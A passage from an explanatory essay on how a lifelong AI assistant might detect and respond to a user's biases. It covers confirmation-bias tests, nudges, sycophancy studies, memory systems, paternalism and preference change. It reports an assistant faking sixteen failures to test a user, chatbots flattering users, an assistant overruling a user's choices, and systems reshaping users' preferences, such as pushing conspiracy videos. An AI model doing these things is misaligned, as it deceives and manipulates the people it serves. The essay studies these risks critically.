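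This suggests waiting for Joan's choices to settle before drawing conclusions from them. But it works only if she eventually learns what is good for her, and some people settle on the wrong thing.

### The confirmation trap

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model how confirmation bias can cause this. Suppose Joan has four routes to work, and a route succeeds if she arrives on time. She keeps a mental tally of each route's successes and failures, so after five successes and one failure she expects a route to succeed five times in six. Each morning she randomly draws a plausible success rate for every route, based on its tally, and takes the route with the highest. With this method, called *Thompson sampling*, she mostly takes her favourite route but sometimes tries one she knows less about.

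A biased Joan updates her tallies correctly but misperceives what happened. If she is confident in a route, she counts a late arrival as a success, perhaps because she tells herself that the roadworks were a one-off. In the simulations, except when confidence is low:

P(counting a failure as a success) = 1 − C × (1 − confidence)²

Confidence here is the success rate she expects, and a smaller C means a stronger bias. If C is 1, she misreads 75% of failures when her confidence is 0.5 and 99% when it is 0.9.

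Each misread failure makes her more confident, so she is more likely to misread the next one and less likely to try another route. Biechy and colleagues prove that she may stay on an inferior route forever, as long as she didn't start out too optimistic about the others. She could escape on any morning, but the probability that she does can shrink so quickly that she may never do so. If her chance of escaping were 1/4 on the first morning, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, she would have a 50% chance of never escaping.

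In one simulation, four options succeeded 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, and users began with a mild preference for the 50% option. After 1,000 rounds, 46% of the biased users were stuck on it. Biased users lost 17 times as much from choosing worse options as unbiased users did.

### A bias that choices can't reveal

Biechy and colleagues also prove that an observer who sees only choices can't detect a simpler, *static* bias, which doesn't depend on confidence. Suppose Joan counts 75% of her successes and 15% of her failures as successes. A route that is on time 60% of the time will seem to her to be on time 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4, or 51%, of the time.

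An unbiased woman could have a route that really is on time 51% of the time, and other routes that are on time as often as Joan perceives hers to be. If both women start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to choose each route on the first morning. They are also equally likely to perceive a success, so they update their beliefs in the same way. This repeats every morning, so their choices have the same probabilities however long anyone watches. In simulations, even the best possible method for telling them apart was right only half the time.

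The bias in this example is fairly harmless, though. If Joan's routes are on time 20%, 35%, 50% and 60% of the time, the rates seem to her to be 27%, 36%, 45% and 51%. The order is the same, so she will still come to prefer the best route. A static bias would make her prefer a worse one if she counted late trips as on time more often than she did punctual ones. It could also do this if she misread some routes more than others, and the same proof would apply.

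The proof also depends on the assistant not having data on how the journeys turned out. A simulated observer that was given the outcomes could tell biased users from unbiased ones, and Joan's assistant could do something similar by logging her arrival times. But it can't log how much she enjoyed an evening on the sofa, so the proof matters most for questions like the one about the gym, where the outcome is how she feels.

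### Deliberate failures

With confirmation bias, unlike static bias, failures can strengthen the person's belief. Biechy and colleagues base a test on this difference. The observer makes the person's favourite option fail repeatedly and checks whether the person gives it up.

Suppose Joan has counted five successes and one failure on her favourite route, and expects the alternatives to succeed 33% and 38% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased Joan has counted 5 successes and 17 failures, expects the route to succeed only 23% of the time, and will probably switch. If she instead misreads all 16 failures as successes, she has counted 21 successes and 1 failure, expects the route to succeed 95% of the time, and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the bias and her initial confidence are strong enough, a long enough run of failures can make the test as accurate as the observer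 likes.

In simulations, the test was 95% accurate after 16 rounds, far fewer than the 260 the proof guarantees. That version forced the user to keep choosing the option. A gentler version made the option fail only when the user chose it. It took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced about 10 failures instead of 16 because they soon switched to something else.

These simulated users were so biased that, at the start of the test, they would have misread 99.97% of failures as successes. When the researchers weakened the bias so that users initially misread about 89%, the test couldn't reach the same accuracy even in 600 rounds. A small language model playing the user never reported more than 35% of failures as successes. Nobody has tried the test on people, but it would probably miss most ordinary confirmation bias.

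The test may also reveal nothing about a static bias. If Joan sometimes overlooks successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, she sees forced failures just as an unbiased person would. If she does sometimes mistake failures for successes, the test provides some information, but Biechy and colleagues haven't worked out how much. They have proved that watching someone's choices doesn't reveal a static bias and that deliberate failures can reveal confirmation bias, but they leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias too.

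Even a perfect result would only show which of two models fits Joan better. She might stay on a bad route out of habit, or because it goes past her sister's house.

### Should an assistant cause failures?

Joan could lose her job if she arrived late sixteen times in a row. Biechy and colleagues consider even sixteen far too disruptive for real use, and say fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

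The best argument on the other side is that a confirmation trap could harm Joan more over thirty years than a few bad weeks would. Doctors sometimes provoke a mild allergic reaction to identify an allergy, but the patient has agreed to this and the doctor is ready to treat the reaction. Joan's consent would protect her but make the result much harder to interpret. If she knows that some of her failures will be artificial, she has a good reason to discount them, which the test counts as a sign of bias.

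The test also misleads people who reason well. If Joan is unbiased, she will believe the false evidence and abandon a good route, leaving her with a less accurate opinion of it than if she were biased and had ignored the evidence. If she ever learns that her assistant faked sixteen delays, she will have reason to doubt it when it reports a real one.

False alarms would be common too. Suppose one person in ten has the bias, and the test is right 95% of the time both for people who have it and for people who don't. Out of 1,000 people, the test would flag 95 of the 100 who have the bias and 45 of the 900 who don't, so about a third of the people flagged would not have it.

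Biechy and colleagues recommend restricting such tests to low-stakes settings, with the person's consent and evidence they can check. A game would qualify, but someone who ignores bad news in a game might not ignore it on the way to work.

### Gentler tests

The assistant can often use real evidence instead. It can show Joan her arrival times and see whether she changes her mind. It can also suggest another route for a week, which would help her directly if she is in a confirmation trap, because she has stopped trying the alternatives. Using a mathematical model of recommendations, Besbes and Kanoria (2024) found in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that initially offering a mix of popular and niche items substantially increased the benefit to users, although the system never measured that benefit.

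Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they are after video sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the videos are probably both valuable and moreish. A company could also ask people how long they had wanted to watch, or suggest a break. If Joan leaves as soon as the break is suggested, impulse was probably keeping her there. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) describes other signals researchers have used, such as whether people return and whether they press a "show me less of this" button. None of these is a good target by itself. For example, a person who never opens the app doesn't regret any time on it, but may be missing something they would have valued.

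The assistant could test Joan's interest in the gym by offering to cancel the reminder. If she wants to keep it after fifty dismissals, that is some evidence she still has the goal, though she may just see cancelling as admitting defeat. On Sunday, when the sofa is less tempting, the assistant could ask whether to book a class for Tuesday. It could also find out whether something practical is stopping her, such as a class that starts before she has eaten.

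Suppose Joan then goes to the gym with a friend, enjoys it, and asks to book again. That would suggest she had been failing at something she wanted to do, although she may also have discovered a new preference. The assistant has to be careful not to manufacture this evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann warn about systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people really like the product. Similarly, if the assistant nags Joan until she goes to the gym, her going is little evidence that she wanted to.

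## What an assistant can do about a bias

Joan is 37 and intends to pay another £100 a month into her pension, but every payday she decides to start next month. Suppose the assistant has asked her about this and is fairly sure that she is biased towards the present. With her employer's matching payment and thirty years of growth, each £100 will be worth £700 when she retires. If she discounts hyperbolically, with k at 0.02 per month, then on payday the £700 is worth 700 ÷ (1 + 0.02 × 360), or £85, to her, so she keeps the £100. A year before a payday, she values the £700 at £83 and the £100 at 100 ÷ (1 + 0.02 × 12), or £81, so she would rather save.

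The assistant could respond in several ways, which take over more and more of the decision:

| Response | What the assistant does about the pension |
|---|---|
| Leave it alone | Nothing |
| Inform | Shows Joan what each £100 would become |
| Warn | Tells her she has postponed the increase eleven times |
| Slow down | Asks for her reason before she postpones it again |
| Nudge | Sets up the increase so that it starts unless she cancels |
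| Boost | Teaches her a better way to weigh present and future money |
| Bind | Helps her commit now to an increase that starts next year |
| Decide | Raises the payment whether or not she agrees |

The order is debatable. A boost takes more of Joan's time than a nudge, for example, but leaves the decision more fully hers.

### Informing, warning and slowing down

Leaving a bias alone is often best. If Joan buys the second-cheapest kettle out of habit, correcting her would take up attention worth more than the money it saved. But if she puts off her pension contributions for a year, she loses twelve payments that would have grown to £8,400, so that delay is worth discussing with her.

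If Joan has forgotten about the matching payment, information helps, and language models are fairly good at supplying it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, which included dividing $2 between today and next week. People said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain. But if Joan already knows what the pension is worth and still postpones it, more information won't help much.

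An assistant can warn a user about a bias, which may reduce the error without eliminating it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who knew that a chatbot might flatter them. They were much less likely to become convinced of something false than users who didn't know, but some still did. Warning the assistant about bias can make its answers worse. In *CogBias* (2026), instructions to avoid bias improved three language models' answers to questions about framing, but reduced their accuracy on questions about hyperbolic discounting from 43% to 22%.

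The assistant could also make Joan think before she decides. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*, and doctors and pilots have long used checklists for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested them on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Both groups relied on bad advice less than people who saw the advice immediately with an explanation. But people liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. If Joan puts off dealing with her pension because she finds it tedious, a compulsory pause could give her another reason to avoid it.

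### Changing the default

A *nudge* shifts behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or altering incentives. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term in 2008. The best-known example is automatic enrolment in a pension that employees can leave. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) recounts an American study in which automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%.

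Much of this gain disappears over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine American pension plans and found that people often change jobs, withdraw their savings when they leave, and opt out of automatic increases. After accounting for this, the paper estimates that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. At firms that introduced automatic enrolment and automatic increases together, the estimated gain fell from 3.5% of income to 0.8% after these corrections, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*.

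Some of the extra saving also comes from borrowing. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024) measures the effects of automatic enrolment using the random order in which the UK introduced it at about 160,000 small employers. Each month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average employee's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, so borrowing offset about a fifth of the gain. Loan defaults fell, however, so the policy doesn't seem to have pushed many people into financial trouble.

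These studies are encouraging for a lifelong assistant because an employer's default ends when the employee leaves, but Joan would keep her assistant. It could set up the same contribution at her next job and ask her to reconsider before she cashed in the old pension. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would preserve more of the gain.

Researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, 2022) combined the results of some 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 67th. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. After correcting for this, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) estimated an average of 0.04, which would move the same person only to the 52nd percentile.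 *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) reports another team's estimate of −0.01.

Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, argues that such averages are meaningless because they combine very different interventions. This seems right for Joan. The average is a reason for her assistant to expect little from a cleverly worded reminder, but the evidence for pension defaults comes from large natural experiments and one randomised roll-out, and doesn't depend on the average.

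### Teaching a better method

A *boost* improves someone's own ability to decide, so it could still help when the assistant isn't there. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, built an automated tutor for a planning game. Players plan a route through a network of hidden gains and losses, and pay a small fee to reveal each one. The tutor gave players feedback on which gains and losses they chose to reveal. This feedback improved their decisions more than conventional training did, and the improvement lasted and carried over to a harder version of the game.

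A nudge can also work well in games of this kind. In one game in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), people earned an average of 161 points without help and 175 when the game offered a default option. Random choices would have earned 150 and perfect ones 184, so the default raised people's share of the possible gain from about a third to about three-quarters. But they had learned nothing that would help them in a game without a default.

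*Leveraging Machine Learning to Automatically Derive Robust Planning Strategies* found that ordinary tutors stopped helping when their model of the world was badly wrong, but a tutor that allowed for errors in its model still improved people's decisions. Joan's assistant would also need to allow for errors, because it can't know what her pension fund will earn or how long she will live.

The hardest test of a boost is whether people use it without a reminder. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students a single training session against confirmation bias. The students also solved a business case, some before the training and some after, without knowing that the two were connected. Those who had trained first were less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the case's initial hypothesis. This is good evidence that training can carry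 over to a new problem, but it doesn't show that a lesson at 37 would still help Joan at 60, or that practising a planning game would help her with her pension.

### Binding and deciding

Joan prefers saving when she looks a year ahead, so the assistant could ask her to decide a year ahead and make the decision hard to reverse, an arrangement called a *commitment device*. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) tested one with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen customers an account that they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or balance they had set. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among these customers than in a control group, although only 28% of those offered the account had opened it.

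That 28% also shows the main limitation. A naive Joan expects to start saving next month anyway, so she sees no reason to bind herself. The assistant could first show her the eleven postponements. It could also suggest a gentler device, such as committing part of her next pay rise to savings, so that her take-home pay never falls. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a scheme like this, and at the first company to try it, members' saving rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. These employees had chosen to join, so some might have increased their saving without it.

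A strict commitment can do harm if circumstances change. If Joan loses her job, she will need the money more than she could have foreseen. She could agree in advance on exceptions that the assistant can check, such as redundancy or illness, and on a waiting period for everything else.

If the assistant simply decided for her, her present bias would no longer matter, but the assistant's own errors would. Language models acting as agents have been more susceptible than people to nudges, according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. A pension provider that made its most expensive fund the default might therefore find Joan's assistant easier to steer than Joan. (Whether the assistant would have any right to overrule her is a separate question.)

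### How agreement makes a bias worse

An assistant can also strengthen a bias by agreeing with it. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. If Joan says that next year would be a more sensible time to start saving, a sycophantic assistant will find reasons why she is right.

The usual explanation is that companies train language models by having people compare two answers, then making the model more likely to produce answers like the one they preferred. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree with its users.

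*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, found that this is only partly true. In the three collections of such comparisons it examined, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors to a public chatbot site, but −2.3 points in a collection designed to represent diverse values in five countries. So a company can reduce the pressure to agree by choosing its raters and examples carefully.

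Companies also use language models to grade answers, which can introduce the same pressure by accident. When the researchers asked a model to write a set of criteria for "supportiveness", the model wrote one that penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". The researchers then trained a small model on this set and 19 others they had picked as likely to encourage agreement. The small model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on the opposite criteria.

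A chatbot that agrees with people can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a game in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to guess the rule behind them. The rule is that all the numbers are even. Suppose Joan thinks this rule and "even numbers going up by two" are equally likely, and offers the second as her guess. The chatbot shows her 8, 10, 12. If that sequence is ten times as probable under her rule as under the true one, Bayes' rule raises her confidence in her guess from 50% to 91%, and another such example raises it to 99%. Her calculation would be correct if the chatbot had picked the examples at random, but it picked them to match her guess.

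In the experiment, 557 people played this game with a chatbot. When it showed them random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% when it behaved as it ordinarily does. Its ordinary behaviour also made people more confident. More people dropped out of the random-number group, which may have inflated that group's success rate, but probably not enough to explain the whole fivefold difference.

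Conlon and Schwardmann's results seem to show the opposite. Their chatbot was sycophantic too, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 experts, 82% had expected the gap to grow. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, so that 77% of its considerations supported the user's leaning, the gap was about the same as without a chatbot.

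The two experiments are compatible, because the chatbot's examples were the only new evidence in the number game, while in the other experiment it also supplied facts and some opposing arguments. An assistant that encourages Joan to wait but mentions the matching payment may still help her, while one that answers "Do people ever regret saving too much?" with five stories of people who did will probably make things worse. People won't reliably notice the difference, since the novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) mostly didn't realise how sycophancy was affecting a chatbot's help.

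Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other language models, including several from the summer of 2026. All of them favoured whatever the user was leaning towards, but newer models were no more sycophantic than those from 2024. Users found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, which suggests that companies have little to gain from making chatbots more sycophantic. But these conversations were short and the chatbot knew nothing about the user, whereas Joan's assistant will know a great deal about her.

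### Profiles and long histories

Knowing about a user tends to make an assistant more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users who deserved some disagreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased wrongful agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about maths and science slightly reduced agreement, so the cause was the personal information and not the extra text. Models also gave in most to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, though these users probably needed it most.

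Real users' histories had similar effects. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from each of 38 students, then asked five models for advice about conflicts in which the person asking had behaved badly. When given a profile summarising a student's chats, three of the models became 45, 33 and 16 percentage points more likely to find no fault with the person. When given the chats themselves, the same three models became only 12, 2 and 4 points more likely to do so. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain some of the difference. GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, showed no significant change with either the profiles or the chats.

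Part of the problem is what memory systems keep. Suppose that at 31 Joan said pensions were pointless because governments keep changing the rules, and the assistant explained why she would still gain from one. If the system records only "Joan thinks pensions are pointless", her opinion will influence the assistant's advice six years later, but the assistant's correction won't.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in three commercial memory systems. The researchers invented conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked a model a related question. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation, but 41.2% of the time when it had only notes taken by a system called Mem0. On questions about science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1% to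 3.5%.

They tried three remedies with Mem0 and checked that each one preserved its ability to recall ordinary facts:

| Version | Adopted the user's moral error | Recalled facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that notes may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes that include the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides of the conversation | 12.8% | 75.7% |

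Summaries worked best, but Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse over time, because their version had no way to reconcile a new summary with an old one. When the assistant's replies were included, the notes often attributed the assistant's corrections to the user. A lifelong record should probably store who said what, and when. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a question calls for factual correction. For example, Joan's assistant doesn't need to know her opinion of pensions to calculate what one would pay.

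Removing memory altogether would also remove the benefit of accurate notes, which is as large as the harm from inaccurate ones. When the invented users had been right, the notes led the model to correct 72% to 87% of its initial mistakes on moral questions.

### Correcting someone who was right

Training a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it less likely to accept valid corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. On one fact-checking test, a model gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given good evidence. Training for both skills at once reduced but did not eliminate this problem. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with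 Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models that had learned to resist users accepted only 27% to 47% of the correct answers that users tentatively suggested.

An assistant that tries to correct Joan's biases can mistake a reasonable choice for a bias, because she often has evidence that it lacks. She may be postponing the pension because she is thinking of moving to Boston and will need cash for the flights and a deposit. On payday, this looks exactly like present bias. If the assistant locks her money away until she is 67, she may have to pay for the move with an expensive loan.

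The more a response takes a decision away from someone, the surer the assistant should be that the person is biased. The threshold rule for interruptions can illustrate this. Suppose a default that Joan can cancel gains her 10 points if she is biased and loses her 2 if she isn't, because she has to notice and undo it. The default is worthwhile if the probability that she is biased is above 2 ÷ 12, or 17%. If deciding for her would gain her 12 points if she is biased and lose her 30 if she isn't, the probability has to be above 30 ÷ 42, or 71%, even before counting any objection she has to being overruled.

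Joan can also tell the assistant about Boston. A sycophantic assistant would accept any reason she gave, and a stubborn one might treat this as her twelfth excuse. A better assistant would ask when she might move and how much she needs, then help her save for that.

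## Who decides what is good for the user

Suppose Joan isn't moving to Boston and has no other reason to keep her £100. Every payday she prefers to spend it, but whenever she thinks a year ahead she prefers to save it. Her assistant has this information and could raise her pension contribution. It would still need a reason to think that her preference for saving should take priority, and that the assistant is entitled to enforce that preference.

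### The case for correcting people

The usual reason appeals to *corrected preferences*, which are what someone would choose if they made no errors of reasoning. The argument goes like this:

1. People often choose badly by their own standards.
2. An assistant can detect when they do, and work out what they would otherwise have chosen.
3. Giving people what they would otherwise have chosen is good for them.
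4. So the assistant should do it.

This is a form of *paternalism*, which means interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) is the best-known defence of a mild version. Thaler and Sunstein want institutions to steer people towards better choices without removing any options, and argue that some steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter, and customers take more of whatever is there. Customers may have no firm preference between cake and fruit for the director to defer to. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that institutions should ask which paternalistic option to choose rather than whether to be paternalistic.

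Joan's assistant is in a similar position. It has to list her pension options in some order, so it can't avoid influencing her. But it could shuffle the list, or ask her how to sort it, without forming any view about what is good for her. And nobody has to raise her payment without asking her.

Hardly anyone denies that people make mistakes by their own standards. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize corrected preferences but accept that households make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for identical gas or electricity. Thaler and Sunstein extend this idea to choices in general. They want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", and count a decision as bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

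### There may be nothing to correct towards

Infante and colleagues object that removing all the errors from people's choices may not leave a preference behind. In one experiment they discuss, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Other students, who were given the mug first and asked what they would sell it for, typically said $7.12. Both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with money, so the difference looks irrational. But it doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

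They then imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much nicer the cake is, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is in front. The director who wants to know what Joe would choose without his errors then learns that the choice would still depend on how the food is arranged.

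The objection is strong for cake but weak for electricity bills, because everybody agrees that a cheaper bill is better. Joan's pension is in between. If she has forgotten her employer's matching payment, reminding her of it is like correcting a bill. But once she knows all the figures, she still has to weigh pleasure at 37 against comfort at 67, and even perfect reasoning may not settle that choice.

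Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, replies by distinguishing between kinds of case. Some people already have a clear preference and need help acting on it, like a driver who needs a map. Some struggle with self-control and would welcome help. Others would be content with either outcome, or would come to prefer whatever the nudge led them to. The standard works well for the driver, but it can't guide the assistant if Joan would be equally content as a saver or a spender. In a 2018 rejoinder, Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of "as judged by themselves", and that sticking to either would have made their book *Nudge* less persuasive. An assistant could easily make the same switch, citing what Joan says when she agrees with it and what a wiser Joan would say when she doesn't.

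Another defence doesn't rely on the imaginary reasoner. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes reasoning well from having consistent preferences, and bases corrected preferences on consistency. Joan's preferences on payday conflict with her preferences a year ahead, so on this view something is wrong even if there is no perfect reasoner inside her. But she could remove the conflict by giving up either preference, so consistency alone doesn't favour saving.

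### Judging by choices alone

Economists have also tried to do without hidden preferences. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, regardless of relevant circumstances such as the time of day, the wording or the order of the list. If the choices conflict, the method does not rank the two options.

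Joan always takes the cheaper of two identical electricity tariffs, so the cheaper one is better for her. But she sometimes saves £100 and sometimes spends it, so we can't tell from her choices which is better. Bernheim and Rangel point out that one could favour the choice made in advance, because distance protects it from temptation, or the choice made later, because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is near. Her choices can't settle which view is right, even if we count how often she makes each one, because someone may think most clearly in unusual circumstances.

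To get more verdicts, Bernheim and Rangel let the observer discard choices that the person made while misunderstanding the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, see no cars and step in front of one coming from the right. This doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, because they thought the road was clear. A *mistake*, on this definition, is a choice that the person made while misunderstanding the options and that conflicts with what they choose when they understand them.

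This gives Joan's assistant a fairly clear rule. The assistant can disregard her choice on the payday screen if the screen hid the matching payment. If she understood the figures, both choices count and the assistant has no grounds to overrule her. The method rightly never overrides a choice that someone makes consistently and with full understanding, but it can't identify a consistent error that doesn't come from misunderstanding. If Joan would spend the money in every circumstance, spending is by definition better for her, however poor she will be at 80. Bernheim and Rangel accept more paternalism where nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with young children or people with severe dementia.

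As with the gym, Joan's behaviour alone won't always show whether she misunderstood, so the assistant may have to ask her.

### The right to be wrong

Even if the assistant has correctly identified a mistake, it may not be entitled to act. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Infante and colleagues discuss, think that corrected preferences are a reasonable guide to welfare but have reservations about nudges. They think steering people other than by rational persuasion reduces their control over their own choices, even when it benefits them.

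In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky and the man knows it, the bystander may only warn him. Joan's assistant can justify stopping a payment to a fraudster while it checks with her, because she almost certainly doesn't want to be robbed and she can release the payment a minute later. It can't justify secretly raising her pension contributions on the same grounds, because her pension is only at risk and there is plenty of time to warn her.

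So the argument for corrected preferences supports only fixing misunderstandings and giving people help with self-control that they have asked for. When Joan understands her options and is torn between them, the assistant has no corrected preference to act on.

### The "now me" and the "future me"

The 2016 workshop's question about the "now me" and the "future me" applies to the pension. Joan gets the £100 at 37 and the £700 at 67, but only Joan at 37 can give the assistant instructions.

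The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a rational choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose spending is 15 points better for Joan now, and saving is 60 points better for her at 67. If her present self has weight w and her future self has weight 1 − w, saving is the better choice when 60 × (1 − w) is greater than 15 × w, which is when w is below 0.8. But nobody can observe the right weights, or check that a point means the same at both ages.

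Some choices also determine who a person becomes. L. A. Paul, another philosopher, argues that a *transformative experience* can change what a person values in ways they can't foresee. Before Joan had her son, a record of her preferences would have given little idea of how she would feel about motherhood. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites both philosophers and notes that a system that learns only from someone's history gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. In its simulations, stronger anchoring to old preferences left people worse off, though updating the user model faster could offset some of the harm.

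Bernheim and Rangel show that if one counts only choices that settle a whole lifetime's spending at once, the best plan for a certain kind of present-biased person is the one they would have chosen at the start. This is because nobody can choose past spending, so there is no evidence of how later selves would rank it. The result therefore doesn't show that younger people judge better. Once the later years arrive, other plans for the remaining money can be just as good by the same method.

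### When an earlier instruction should bind

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger, so the assistant must disobey either her earlier instruction or her later one.

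Some cases are easier. At 45, Joan asks her assistant never to send an email to her manager after eleven at night. At 11.40 one evening she writes a furious one and tells the assistant to send it. The assistant should probably hold it until morning. She foresaw this situation, she asked for her objection to be ignored, and the delay does little harm because she can still send the email at eight. Suppose instead that at 30 she told the assistant never to let her give up on becoming head of the pharmacy, and at 52 she wants to work three days a week. She couldn't have foreseen what she would know and care about 22 years later, so the assistant should not hold her to the old instruction.

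Alice's case depends on facts that the example leaves out. If she asks for one burger late on a Friday, she is probably in the state she was guarding against. But if she has asked calmly for two weeks and her doctor has cleared her, she has changed her mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that an AI system should follow some changes in people's moral judgements, such as those that come from thinking harder, and may ignore others, so it has to understand what caused them.

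A waiting period is a reasonable compromise, since a passing urge will usually fade and a real change of mind will survive it. The assistant's power matters too. Alice can order the burger from her phone, so a refusal only slows her down. An assistant that controls all of Joan's money can make a refusal final, and should bind her only in ways she can undo without its permission. (Advance wishes in dementia raise a harder version of this problem.)

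### Satisfying people by changing them

So far Joan's preferences have changed by themselves, but an assistant that talks to her every day will also change them. If its designers train it to maximise her satisfaction, it can succeed either by giving her what she wants or by changing her wants to ones that are easier to satisfy. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice's assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the original instruction.

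Designers usually represent what a person wants by a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, written θ, which the system's own actions can alter:

total score = the sum, over all steps, of R_θ(what happens at that step)

The same action has several scores, and someone has to decide which θ to use. Suppose a system can show conspiracy videos to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first video scores −100 by his present standards, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further video +100. After three videos the total is +100. A system that scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

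Following a user's original wishes instead would protect Bob, but the same approach can harm other users. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he turns out to hate it.

They compare eight rules and find a serious problem with each:

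| The system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| What the person wants at each moment | It converts Bob because he will enjoy the later videos |
| What the person wants at the end | Any influence is fine if the person finally approves |
| What the person wanted at the start | It locks in old wishes, or makes Derek miserable |
| What the person would have come to want without the system | It can't help people improve on that, and can still push Derek into poetry |
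| What the person wants at each moment, without altering how their wants develop | Often it can do almost nothing |
| What the person wants right now, ignoring all later steps | It offers clickbait, and can't plan |
| One set of wants that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can still change the person |
| Only what every possible version of the person prefers to having no system | Often it can do nothing at all |

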